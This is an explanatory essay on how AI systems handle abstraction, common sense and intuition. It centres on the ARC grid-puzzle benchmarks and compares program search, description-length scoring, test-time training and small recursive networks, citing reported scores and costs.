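# Abstraction, common sense and intuition in artificial systems: what current approaches can and cannot do

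## What the three abilities are and how machines are tested for them

People use abstraction, common sense and intuition all day, mostly without noticing, but machines have long had trouble matching these abilities. Artificial intelligence researchers were interested in the first two from the start. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which gave the field its name, included a plan to find how machines could "form abstractions and concepts". John McCarthy, who co-wrote the proposal, soon put "common sense" in the title of one of the field's first papers. Intuition became a topic through research on chess masters, who seemed to find their best moves before doing any calculation.

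Abstraction means finding the rule or concept that different cases share and applying it to new cases. Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the word "bridge" as an example. A person who knows bridges over rivers can see that a leg stretched from a couch to a coffee table is also a bridge, and can easily understand a bridge loan or bridging the gender gap. These cases look nothing alike, but they share a relation, in which something joins two sides across a gap. Mitchell argues that people extend the concept to new cases by analogy, mapping the essence of one situation onto another.

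Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, events and people that almost everyone has, together with the ability to draw ordinary conclusions from it. People can immediately say what would happen if they drove across a raised drawbridge (another of Mitchell's examples), although few of them have ever seen it happen. In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2021) emphasize the ability. They define common sense as the effective use of everyday experience to reach practical goals, so a store of facts is not enough, however large. For example, someone who sees a grizzly bear beside the car and stays in the cabin is using common sense, whereas knowing whether the bear outweighs a wheelbarrow is only trivia.

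Intuition is a fast judgement that comes from recognising a pattern, without step-by-step reasoning. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) points out that anyone can hear tiredness in a familiar voice on the phone. Few people could say which features of the sound reveal it.

The three abilities overlap. Abstraction can be slow, as when a student works out what several physics problems have in common, but it is often automatic. A listener who answers a friend's story with "the same thing happened to me" has matched two outwardly different events without visible effort. Common sense also operates mostly without deliberation. Brachman and Levesque place it between habit and analysis. In their account, people drive to work by rote, use common sense to find a quick explanation or next step when something odd happens, and think carefully only if that fails. They doubt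 that common sense belongs wholly to what psychologists call System 1 (fast, automatic thinking) or System 2 (slow, effortful thinking). Intuition can also draw on expertise that goes well beyond common sense, as when a nurse with years of experience in a ward feels that an infant is about to fall ill.

### The systems

A symbolic system is a program that works on explicit rules, facts or programs that a person can read. One example is the Structure-Mapping Engine, an early program for finding analogies. A person or another program first writes down two situations as logical statements, such as that planets revolve around the sun and that electrons revolve around a nucleus. The engine pairs relations that have the same name, then pairs the objects that play the same role in them (planet with electron, sun with nucleus), and ranks the complete sets of pairings by how coherent they are. A person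 can inspect every step. In Mitchell's view, the trouble is that somebody must first decide how to write the situations down, and real situations do not come already divided into objects and relations.

A neural network is a system whose behaviour depends on numerical weights learned from data. It takes numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, multiplies them by its weights and combines the results through many layers. Its output is also numbers, such as a probability for each possible label. During training, a procedure compares the output with the right answer and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many such shifts, the network may label new photographs well, even though nobody has written a rule for recognising dogs and nobody can simply read one off the weights.

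A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a passage, it produces a probability for every possible next word or word fragment; software picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions. People write about cooking, quarrels, weather and nearly everything else, so the network's weights can end up encoding a good deal of everyday knowledge that no one entered as facts.

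A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Developers usually reward outputs whose final answers pass a check, which makes the kinds of steps that led to those answers more likely. Longer chains take more computation, and developers often let users choose how much to use. A language model that answers immediately is closer to intuition, as defined above, than a reasoning model is.

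### One grid puzzle, step by step

The best-known test of abstraction in machines is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which the software engineer François Chollet published in 2019. An ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, discuss a very easy task in this format, from a related collection named ConceptARC. With invented colours it could look like this:

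| | Input grid (one row) | Output grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example | red, red, blue, green, green | blue |
| Example | yellow, yellow, yellow, grey, pink, pink, pink | grey |
| Example | green, green, red, blue, blue | red |
| New grid | orange, orange, grey, yellow, yellow | ? |

The output is always a single cell. Its colour changes from pair to pair but always matches the colour in the middle of the row, so the answer for the new grid is one grey cell.

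An answer must match the correct grid exactly. A grey grid two cells wide scores zero, and on a 30-by-30 grid, one wrong cell out of 900 fails the task. In the ARC Prize competitions, a solver gets two attempts, and the task counts as solved if either is right. People see the colours, but language models usually receive the same grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour, so the first row might read 2 2 1 3 3.

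Infinitely many rules fit any handful of examples, so the solver needs prior assumptions that make "the middle" a natural guess. Chollet built the tasks on core knowledge, the basic notions of object, number, space and goal that psychologists think humans have from infancy, so that a solver would need as little learned knowledge as possible. Beger and colleagues add an unstated convention that solvers should prefer a simple combination of these notions to a complicated one if both fit the examples. The original collection is now called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation has followed it with ARC-AGI-2, which contains more grid puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3, which consists of unfamiliar games without instructions.

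The puzzles are based on Chollet's definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from these to new cases. His formula divides generalisation difficulty by the sum of prior knowledge and experience. Suppose two programs start with the same prior knowledge and learn to play a board game equally well, but one needs twenty games to get there and the other needs twenty million. By this definition, the first is far more intelligent. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence because, as ARC Prize puts it, developers with unlimited training data can "buy" it.

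*PotARCin* (2026), a study of ARC-AGI-1, applies these terms to a single puzzle, treating the demonstrations as the experience and the inferred rule as the skill. This works well for a person new to the format, but less well for a neural network that has already trained on thousands of similar puzzles. On a strict reading of the definition, that training belongs in the denominator too, but a plain percentage of solved tasks does not adjust for it.

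### Scores and abilities

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, the score on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. Beger and colleagues apply this distinction to ARC-style puzzles and note that a subject can have either one without the other. For example, a girl who is good at arithmetic might fail an exam because she took it without her glasses and misread half the digits. Her performance would be poor even though her competence had not changed.

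The opposite error, a high score without the ability, often comes from a shortcut, which is a pattern that gives right answers on the test but is not the concept the testers had in mind. In every example of the coloured rows above, the middle colour is also the rarest, so a solver that always outputs the rarest colour will produce a grey cell for the new grid and get full marks. Given the row red, blue, blue, green, green, the same solver will output red, although the middle colour is blue. A tester who checks only output grids will miss the shortcut unless the middle colour is not the rarest in some of the new grids.

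Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Suppose a common-sense quiz includes the question of why nobody should leave a candle on a hot radiator. A blogger posts the quiz with its answers, an AI company collects the blog as training data, and the company's next model gives the correct answer, that the candle would melt. A tester then changes the radiator to a cold windowsill in January, and the model still gives the same answer, because it got the original question right by having the page in its training data.

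The standard defence is to keep some test items secret. Chollet published 800 of the 1,000 tasks in the original ARC collection and kept the rest for private evaluation. But secrecy does little against near-copies that other people write as practice material, and nothing against shortcuts.

### Intuition as recognition, and when to trust it

Before testing machines for intuition, researchers need to settle what an expert's intuition consists of, and they have disagreed about this. The plainest account is in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992) by Herbert Simon, who helped to found both artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology. Simon imagines a gifted cook who is asked how long a dish should stay in the oven. She answers, then says she has no systematic rules and just uses her intuition. In Simon's account, the situation provides a cue, the cue gives her access to something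 in memory, and what she finds there is the answer: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." She cannot explain how she knows for the same reason that nobody can describe a friend's face well enough for a stranger to pick it out.

Much of the support came from chess. Simon and William Chase estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns at a glance. A master who plays many weaker opponents at once chooses moves almost entirely by recognition, and according to Simon plays only a little worse than in a tournament. He also thought that a symbolic system could do the same with if-then rules, which he called productions. For example, one rule might retrieve a diagnosis when certain symptoms appear, and another might retrieve a treatment for that diagnosis. A large set of productions lets the system find relevant knowledge quickly, as a very good index does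 for an encyclopedia.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, of the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980) that learners depend less on abstract principles and more on concrete experience as they get better. Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, writes that an instructor starts by breaking the task into features that a novice can recognise without regard to context. A driving teacher, for example, might give beginners a rule about the speed at which to change gear. An expert driver no longer relies on the rule and responds to the whole situation. Rousse and Dreyfus (2021) restate the brothers' claim that, when things go normally, experts don't solve problems or make decisions but simply "do what normally works". The brothers concluded that no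 rule-based program could capture expertise. The psychologist Fernand Gobet criticised the model for ignoring important findings from other fields, and Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) replied that he had read it too selectively.

Both sides accept that expert intuition comes from experience and that experts often cannot explain it. They disagree about whether what experts learn takes the form of rules at all, even unconscious ones. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect infants developing life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and drew up a list of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. The work led to a training programme for new nurses. This favours Simon, because it shows that at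 least some intuitive knowledge can be put into words, but it does not show that the nurses had been applying such a list. A neural network can recognise a pattern without an if-then rule written anywhere in it, so the Dreyfus objection has much more force against symbolic systems than against networks.

Neither account settles when an intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement and Klein the successes of people such as fire commanders, so they expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. There are probably some signs before a burning building collapses, and an experienced commander has seen many of them. A stock trader may have just as many years of experience, but if public information could predict how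 a share will do, the price would already reflect it. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. His hunches kept coming true because he did not wash his hands between patients and was spreading the disease himself.

Confidence is not a reliable guide to whether an intuition is right, because wrong intuitions feel the same as right ones. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the price that comes to mind for the ball is ten cents, but the correct answer is five. Kahneman and Klein advise looking at the environment and at the judge's history of learning in it, and almost the same advice applies to machines. Chess has fixed rules and a clear result at the end of every game, and a program can play itself millions of times,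 so both the environment and the opportunity to learn are close to ideal. A network trained on share prices also gets plenty of feedback, but its environment has very little to learn. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that an algorithm may still do somewhat better than a person there, because it applies a weak cue the same way every time.

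## Abstraction by searching for programs

Program search, also called program synthesis, is one way to make a symbolic system abstract. The system looks for a combination of simple operations that turns every example input into its output. A programmer writes these operations, called primitives, in advance. For grid puzzles, they might flip a grid left to right, replace one colour with another, or crop the grid to its largest object. The system chains primitives into programs, runs each program on the example inputs and discards those that give wrong outputs. It then runs the shortest remaining program on the new grid. That program is the abstraction, and a person can read it.

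### Counting bits

To prefer the shortest program, a system needs a measure of length, and it helps if the same measure can deal with programs that are nearly right. Most researchers use the description-length criterion, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978. Imagine that Ana has to send the example outputs to Ben, who already has the inputs and the list of primitives. She can send a program, followed by corrections for any cells that it gets wrong. The best program is the one that makes her whole message shortest:

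total length = bits for the program + bits for what the program fails to explain

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one item out of 100 takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and picking one of ten colours takes about 3.3. Here is a small invented task, in which each digit is a cell, slashes separate the rows, and 0 is black, 1 blue, 2 red, 3 green and 4 yellow:

| | Input | Output |
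| --- | --- | --- |
| Example 1 | 200 / 030 / 002 | 001 / 030 / 100 |
| Example 2 | 220 / 000 / 400 | 011 / 000 / 004 |
| Example 3 | 000 / 200 / 204 | 000 / 001 / 401 |

The rule is to flip the grid left to right and turn red cells blue. Suppose there are 100 primitives, so each costs 6.6 bits, and that "recolour" also needs two colours, at 3.3 bits each. The three outputs have 27 cells, and a wrong cell could have any of nine other colours. That makes 243 possible corrections, so each one costs about 7.9 bits. (The sums leave out the few bits that say where the program ends and how many corrections follow.)

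| What Ana sends | Program | Wrong cells | Corrections | Total bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No program, every output cell in full | 0 | all 27 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| Recolour red to blue | 13.2 | 12 | 94.8 | 108.0 |
| Flip | 6.6 | 6 | 47.4 | 54.0 |
| Flip, then recolour red to blue | 19.8 | 0 | 0 | 19.8 |
| Flip, recolour, then erase any shape larger than five cells | 29.7 | 0 | 0 | 29.7 |

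The last two programs both fit the examples perfectly because none of the examples contains a large shape, but they would give different answers on a new grid that contained one. The criterion favours the shorter program by 9.9 bits. If each extra bit halves a program's prior probability, as in the usual probabilistic interpretation, the shorter program is about a thousand times more likely.

The program in the second row only recolours, which is half of the correct rule, but it makes the message longer than sending the outputs in full. A search that builds programs one step at a time and keeps only those that shorten the message would discard it. In this task the search can still succeed by finding the flip first. In a puzzle where neither half shortens the message without the other, it would discard both.

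Ferré (2021), in *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge*, used description length to solve real ARC tasks. His system searches for models that can both parse existing grids and generate new ones, and it favors those that compress the grids most. Over a year of development, the number of tasks it solved rose from 5 to 29 of the 400 training tasks, with 30 seconds of computing per task. That is only about 7%, on public tasks, although the system also explains how it arrived at each model. Description length is also central to *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) and *MADIL* (2025). CompressARC, which won third place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards, applies the same idea without requiring readable programs. It uses a neural network trained on a single puzzle and reaches about 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

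### Why the search explodes

With 100 primitives there are 100 programs of one step, 10,000 of two steps and 100 million of four. A computer that tests a million programs a second needs under two minutes to test all the four-step programs, almost three hours for five steps and about 300 years for eight. These counts are too low, because many primitives need settings. "Recolour" alone has 90 versions, one for each pair of different colours.

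A solver can avoid some of this work by storing the grids it has already produced. For example, flipping a grid twice in the same direction gives back the original, so the solver can skip every program that starts with those two flips. The number of distinct results still grows very fast with each step.

A guide that uses the puzzle to propose likely programs first helps much more. It can be a set of hand-written hints or a trained network like those that suggest moves in chess and Go programs. If each proposal is an independent draw with probability p of being the right program, the search needs about 1/p proposals on average. For blind guessing among four-step programs, p is one in 100 million. If a guide gives the correct primitive a 30% chance at each step, p rises to 0.3⁴, or 0.0081, and the search needs about 120 proposals on average. A search with this guide can take thousands of times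 longer per proposal than blind search and still finish far sooner.

By the same formula, a guide that is just as good at three of the steps but gives the correct primitive only one chance in a thousand at the fourth needs an average of 37,000 proposals, up from about 120. Because a guide learns from past puzzles, it is especially likely to be badly wrong about one step when a puzzle is built around a new idea.

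Good guides are also hard to build. Researchers at the technology company Cognizant tried to train a network to score candidate grids and so steer an evolutionary search towards the right answer. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that this worked less well than they had hoped, and that a second network, which they had built only to supply candidates, was more useful.

### Hand-made concepts and learned ones

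Programs that looked for shared structure existed long before ARC. The analogy engine that paired planets with electrons was based on structure mapping, the theory that a good analogy preserves relations between things more than their surface features. The theory is similar to the description-length criterion because it ranks a connected system of relations above a set of unrelated matches. But as Mitchell complained, someone has to write the descriptions before the program can compare them.

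Copycat, which Mitchell built with Douglas Hofstadter in the 1980s, was an attempt to do that part too. It solves puzzles about strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, what should happen to iijjkk? Most people answer iijjll, which requires seeing the string as three pairs of letters. Copycat starts with the bare letters and runs many small routines in a partly random order. Some detect that two neighbouring letters are the same or follow each other in the alphabet, some build groups, and others propose or break up correspondences between the strings. The program chooses almost at random when it has found little structure, and less randomly as it builds a coherent interpretation. It can also replace one concept with a related one, for example by changing the last group of letters where the original change affected the last letter. However, Copycat works only on letter strings, and Hofstadter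 and Mitchell supplied all its concepts by hand.

Johan Sokrates Wind won the first ARC contest, in 2020, by writing more than a hundred grid transformations and a program that tried chains of them until some fitted the examples. It solved about 20% of the hidden tasks, and Ferré describes it as brute-force search. When a chain also gave the right answer for the new grid, the program had abstracted in the sense that it had found a shared rule and applied it. It gets much less credit by Chollet's measure of efficiency, because the useful concepts came from Wind and the computer mostly added speed. In a 2024 post on combining program search with deep learning, ARC Prize says that brute-force search shows skill but not intelligence.

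DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues introduced around 2020, learns some of its own primitives by repeating a cycle. First it searches for programs that solve a set of training problems. It then finds pieces that recur in the solutions and adds them to its library when this reduces the total length of the library and solutions, which is the description-length criterion again. Finally, it runs random programs built from the enlarged library to make practice problems, and trains a neural network to predict which parts of the library a problem needs. The network guides the next round of search. On list-processing problems, DreamCoder built a routine for finding the largest element, used it to build one for the nth largest, and could then use that to sort a list in a few steps.

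A library helps by shortening the programs the system has to find. If two primitives often occur together and the system stores the pair as a new primitive, a four-step program that contains the pair needs only three steps. There are 100 million four-step programs over the original 100 primitives, but only about a million three-step programs over 101. A library of rarely used pieces makes the search larger. Doubling the number of primitives to 200 without shortening any solution multiplies the number of four-step programs by 16.

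### Language models as program writers

Language models have been trained on an enormous amount of computer code, so they can guide the search without a purpose-built library. They write programs in an ordinary language such as Python, and a computer runs each program on the examples to see if it works. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), Greenblatt sampled about 5,000 programs for every puzzle from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. He picked the 12 most promising, showed the model what each one produced and how that differed from the correct output, and sampled about 3,000 attempted repairs. He then chose the answers to submit by a vote among the programs that reproduced all the examples. This method solved about half of the puzzles, which were from the public part of ARC-AGI-1.

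The sample sizes roughly indicate how often GPT-4o wrote the right program. If each sample has a one in 5,000 chance of being right, 5,000 independent samples will include a right one about 63% of the time. That chance is very low by human standards, since nobody needs thousands of attempts at these puzzles. It is still vastly higher than in blind search, because a Python program for one puzzle can be hundreds of characters long.

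The next step was to let the model learn from its own attempts. SOAR, the system in Pourcel and colleagues' *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025), alternates between two phases. In the search phase, a language model writes programs and revises the better ones. In the learning phase, the developers train the model further on what the search produced, including the failures. A program that gives the wrong outputs for one puzzle is correct for a puzzle with those outputs as its answers, so nearly every failed attempt can become a solved practice problem. Researchers call this hindsight learning. SOAR eventually solved 52% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test set. Pourcel and colleagues report that two much stronger models of the time, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 8% and 20.75%. This comparison does not separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of making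 many attempts. ARC Prize notes that SOAR also did not use hand-made primitives or a collection of human solutions.

The approach then did badly on ARC-AGI-2. In Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, one of two developers recounts how they spent about three months extending SOAR to the new puzzles and scored 1.67% on ARC Prize's semi-private set, or two tasks out of 120. *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge* (Barbadillo, 2025) describes a similar loop that keeps training the model while it works on a puzzle. Barbadillo found that search with learning beat search alone for the same number of attempts, which supports the main idea behind SOAR. His system still solved none of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and he describes the work as unfinished.

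Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) surveyed 82 approaches to the ARC benchmarks and found that program synthesis, neural networks and mixtures of the two all scored a third to a half as high on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1. Program search's fall from 52% to almost nothing is much steeper, but those scores come from different teams, test sets and computing budgets.

### AlexNot: search with no neural network

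*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program that attempts ARC-AGI-2 without a neural network. Given the results above, few people would have expected much from such a program. Its name is evidently a joke about AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 started the boom in deep learning.

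The paper's title outlines the method. "Compression" refers to the description-length criterion, as AlexNot looks for the programs that best compress the examples. Its evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate programs, makes changed versions of them and retains the better ones. The "intuition" comes from explicitly coded pattern-matchers for core knowledge, which detect features of the grids and guide the search towards programs that might explain them. This is quite close to Simon's account of expertise. AlexNot produces a weighted collection of programs, so it can offer several answers and estimate how likely each is. A person can read all of its reasoning.

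Case and Danger report that AlexNot solves 16 of the 120 tasks (13.33%) in the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set, using 30 seconds of processor time and costing $0.000035 per task. They say its score is comparable to those of the top three entries in the 2025 contest and that it is more than 5,000 times cheaper. When they combined it with NVARC, the neural solver that won that contest, the pair scored 31.53% on the contest's Kaggle leaderboard.

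Case and Danger published the paper themselves, and no other group seems to have reproduced the results, though the code is public. The 13.33% is the weaker evidence of the two figures because the public tasks come with public answers. Even a system with no training can overfit these tasks if its programmers choose primitives or pattern-matchers with them in mind. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists all entrants' public-set scores as self-reported and unverified.

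The comparison with the 2025 winners also needs some care. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports scores of 24.03% for NVARC and 12.64% for the third-placed team, both on private tasks. AlexNot's public score is therefore level with third place and well short of first. Its cost advantage is more solid. *ARC Prize 2025* gives a cost of about $0.20 per task for the contest entries, over 5,000 times AlexNot's figure. AlexNot's figure implies a price of less than half a cent for an hour on one processor core, which is low for a big cloud company, but even at ten times that price AlexNot would be more than 500 times cheaper.

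The combined score is better evidence because Kaggle computes it on tasks that entrants cannot see. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the standings during the contest come from the semi-private set, while a separate private set decides the winners. Case and Danger report the 31.53% score for their own entry, and it is provisional until ARC Prize announces the results, which it is due to do on 4 December 2026.

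They take it as a sign that neural and symbolic methods do better together than alone. This is plausible, since two solvers that work so differently will probably fail on different puzzles, and the contest allows two guesses per grid. But the published numbers don't establish it. AlexNot's score comes from the public set, the pair's from the semi-private set, and NVARC's from the private set, or from the public leaderboard if NVIDIA's announcement of the win is correct. If NVARC alone would have scored 24.03% on the semi-private tasks, AlexNot added about nine puzzles, or fewer if NVARC would have scored higher. Running each solver alone on the same tasks would settle this.

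When ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-2, it removed the puzzles that brute-force search could solve and usually combined two or more rules in each remaining puzzle. If AlexNot's score of 13.33% holds up on hidden tasks, hand-written guidance can take search well beyond what Wind's method could do, with very little computing. Case and Danger present AlexNot as a proof of concept and don't want the field to go back to purely symbolic systems.

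### Where program search runs out

People shaped all of these systems before the search began. Someone chose AlexNot's pattern-matchers, just as Wind chose his transformations. Case and Danger say that Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped with the code and research, so a neural network contributed to AlexNot even though none runs inside it. Defenders can fairly reply that people also bring core knowledge to these puzzles, so a solver should be allowed some, but it is hard to say where core knowledge stops. "Count the objects" clearly belongs to it, while "extend each line until it hits a wall, then turn right" looks more like the answer to a particular puzzle.

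The choice of primitives also determines which program is shortest. In the coloured-row puzzle described earlier, the intended rule was to output the colour of the middle cell, but outputting the rarest colour gave the same answers. Suppose a system has a primitive for the rarest colour but none for the middle cell, which it has to find in three steps by measuring the row, halving the length and reading off the cell at that position. At 6.6 bits per step, the rarest-colour rule takes 6.6 bits and the intended rule 19.8. Both fit every example, so the system picks the rarest-colour rule because it is shorter. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another provably changes the length of the shortest description by no more than a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between them. This bound is too loose to determine which rule is shorter here, because the translator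 may take thousands of bits and rival rules for a grid puzzle often differ by only ten or twenty.

DreamCoder eases the problem by learning new primitives, but it still needs a starting set and a supply of related tasks. With language models, the prior knowledge is in the weights, which makes it much broader and much harder to inspect.

The description-length criterion can tolerate some noise. If one output cell in the small task above were wrong by accident, a solver that required a perfect fit would reject the correct program. With this criterion, correcting that cell adds 7.9 bits, for a total of 27.7, which is still far less than the total for flipping alone. Case and Danger also built a version of AlexNot for sparse, noisy measurements taken over time, and report that it rediscovered known differential equations from physics, the life sciences and business.

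Perception is harder for program search. An ARC grid is already divided into cells with exact colours, but a solver still has to decide whether two cells that touch only at a corner belong to one object, or whether black is the background or a shape. In two photographs of the same printed puzzle, almost every pixel will differ, and a program can't apply an operation like "turn red cells blue" until the cells have been found. Neural networks are good at finding them, which is the main practical argument for combining neural networks with program search.

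Some concepts may have no short program. Nobody has written a brief, exact rule for what makes something a chair, or for when a loan counts as a bridge. Given examples of such a concept, a search will run out of time or settle on a program with so many special cases that it is hardly better than a list of the examples' answers, which doesn't help with new cases.

One way around this is to write the rule in ordinary language. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman switched from having a language model write Python programs for ARC tasks to having it write instructions in English. The model, xAI's Grok 4, writes 30 candidate instructions for a puzzle. If none works perfectly on the examples, it revises the best five one at a time, and if that fails too, it writes five more after seeing the best ones together. The system tries at most 40 instructions, whereas Greenblatt's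 sampled thousands of programs. It scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. Much of the improvement over the Python attempts is probably due to a stronger model, but English can also express things that are awkward to program, such as "complete the pattern as if the grey shape were covering it". The drawback is that a language model also has to carry out the instruction, so a correct rule can still produce a wrong output.

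## Abstraction by neural networks on grid puzzles

A neural network can also produce the output grid directly, without writing a program that a person could read. The obvious method is to train it on many puzzles, fix its weights and then give it new ones. But every ARC task has its own rule, and *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) argues that a solver has to adapt to each task, not just fetch and apply memorised patterns. Some developers therefore continue training the network on each new puzzle. Others train small networks only on puzzles, and often continue training them on each new one too. The big AI companies mostly rely on reasoning models, which try out rules in a chain of thought.

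### Test-time training

Test-time training means adjusting a network's weights on the examples of one task before answering that task. A task comes with a new grid and only a few example pairs, which are far too few to train on, so the software first makes more. It picks one example, hides its output and treats it as the test in a practice puzzle. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024) describes this step, which never requires the answer to the new grid. The software then makes altered copies of the practice puzzle by rotating or reflecting all its grids, swapping colours and changing the order of the examples.

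For a puzzle with three examples and four colours, there are three choices of pretend test, two orders for the other two examples, eight combinations of rotation and reflection, and 5,040 ways to recolour it. Multiplied together, these give 241,920 possible practice puzzles.

A copy's rule can differ from the original. If the original rule is flipping the grid left to right and turning red cells blue, a quarter turn and a colour swap might change it to flipping the grid top to bottom and turning green cells yellow. This does no harm, because all the grids in a copy change in the same way and still share one rule.

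Next, the software trains the network on a sample of the copies. In *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025), this takes 64 training steps and an average of 51 seconds per task on a consumer graphics card. The network has already had 98 hours of general puzzle training on a much faster processor. Developers often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) reports that a separate adapter for each ARC task worked better than one shared by all, so much of the benefit seems to be specific to the puzzle.

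The network answers several altered versions of the new grid, and the software reverses the alteration in each answer. The software then submits the two most frequent or most probable answers.

Adjusting a network's weights to fit a single task is also a kind of search. *ARC Prize 2025* describes the adjusted weights as a solver program for that task. Training avoids much of the combinatorial explosion of program search, because at each step it calculates which small changes to the weights would bring the outputs closer to the right ones. But nobody can read the resulting program or check it for a shortcut.

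The ARChitects team won the 2024 contest with test-time training, scoring 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Cole and Osman (2025), in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, report 58% on the private tasks for their version of the method. NVARC, the 2025 winner, built on the ARChitects' system and added many practice puzzles. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), its developers generated more than 100,000 new puzzles by mixing concepts from existing ones. According to NVIDIA, whose researchers built NVARC, the main network has four billion parameters (weights), which is small for a language model.

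### Small networks trained only on puzzles

NVARC's network had learned from ordinary text before it trained on any puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model, which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, introduced, had not. It has seven million parameters in two layers, and it uses those layers over and over. Its input is a grid, together with a learned code that identifies the puzzle. It starts with a rough answer and a block of working notes, both in the form of numbers, and then repeats two operations:

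notes ← network(grid, answer, notes), six times

answer ← network(answer, notes), once

The model repeats this sequence three times per round for 16 rounds. That makes 336 passes through the same two layers, equivalent to a network 672 layers deep. During training, the software compares the answer with the correct grid after every round, so the model learns to improve on its current answer. For ARC, it makes about 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and outputs the most common answer across them.

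The model solved 44.6% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, compared with 21% for a network of 27 million parameters that answered in one go. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, scored 15.8%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that recursion helps because a tiny network is less prone to overfitting, but says she has no theory to support this. Although the model is small, training it took about three days on four H100 data-centre processors. It also has to train on the example pairs of the evaluation puzzles, though not on their test answers, to learn a code for each puzzle.

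VARC treats ARC as a vision problem. It draws each grid on a canvas of fixed size and uses an image network with 18 million parameters to turn one picture into another. Before answering a puzzle, it trains on that puzzle and 50 altered copies of it. It then chooses its answer by a vote among its predictions. It scored 54.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, tested how much of this performance comes from earlier training. They gave both models matched amounts of training and had them handle each evaluation puzzle separately. With no earlier training, VARC started from random weights for each puzzle, trained only on copies of that puzzle's examples, and solved 35.5% of the tasks. When it was first trained on the 400 public training tasks, its best score rose to 40%. The Tiny Recursive Model scored 19.6% without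 this earlier training and 37.5% with it. These are single runs, so small differences mean little.

VARC's original 54.5% also relied on RE-ARC, a set of programs that generate unlimited new examples for the 400 training tasks. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck left RE-ARC out, which probably explains most of the gap. A person had to understand each task to write its generator, so the original score partly reflects human abstraction.

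Cognizant's transformer, which came out of a failed attempt to guide an evolutionary search, has the highest ARC-AGI-1 score of these small systems. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. This one has 75 million parameters and a vocabulary of 14 symbols: ten colours and four markers for things like the end of a row. The network receives each grid as a string, so Cognizant preserves the layout by attaching three coordinates to every cell, for its row, column and grid. Given an example pair and the new input grid, the network generates the output cell by cell. Simple symbolic checks then discard impossible answers, such as a grid of the wrong size when all the examples share a size ratio. Training the network to predict four symbols ahead instead of one raised the score from about 70% to 76%. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one H100.

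In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde also trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on a gaming graphics card. It scored about the same as the Tiny Recursive Model.

These results show that a high ARC-AGI-1 score doesn't require wide reading or billions of parameters. But the same networks do badly on ARC-AGI-2. The Tiny Recursive Model falls from 44.6% to 7.8%, Vakde's transformer from 44% to 7%, and Cognizant's from about 76% to 17% (or from 80% to 22% with eight networks voting). They keep roughly a sixth to a quarter of their ARC-AGI-1 scores, whereas ARC solvers in general kept a third to a half in the survey mentioned earlier.

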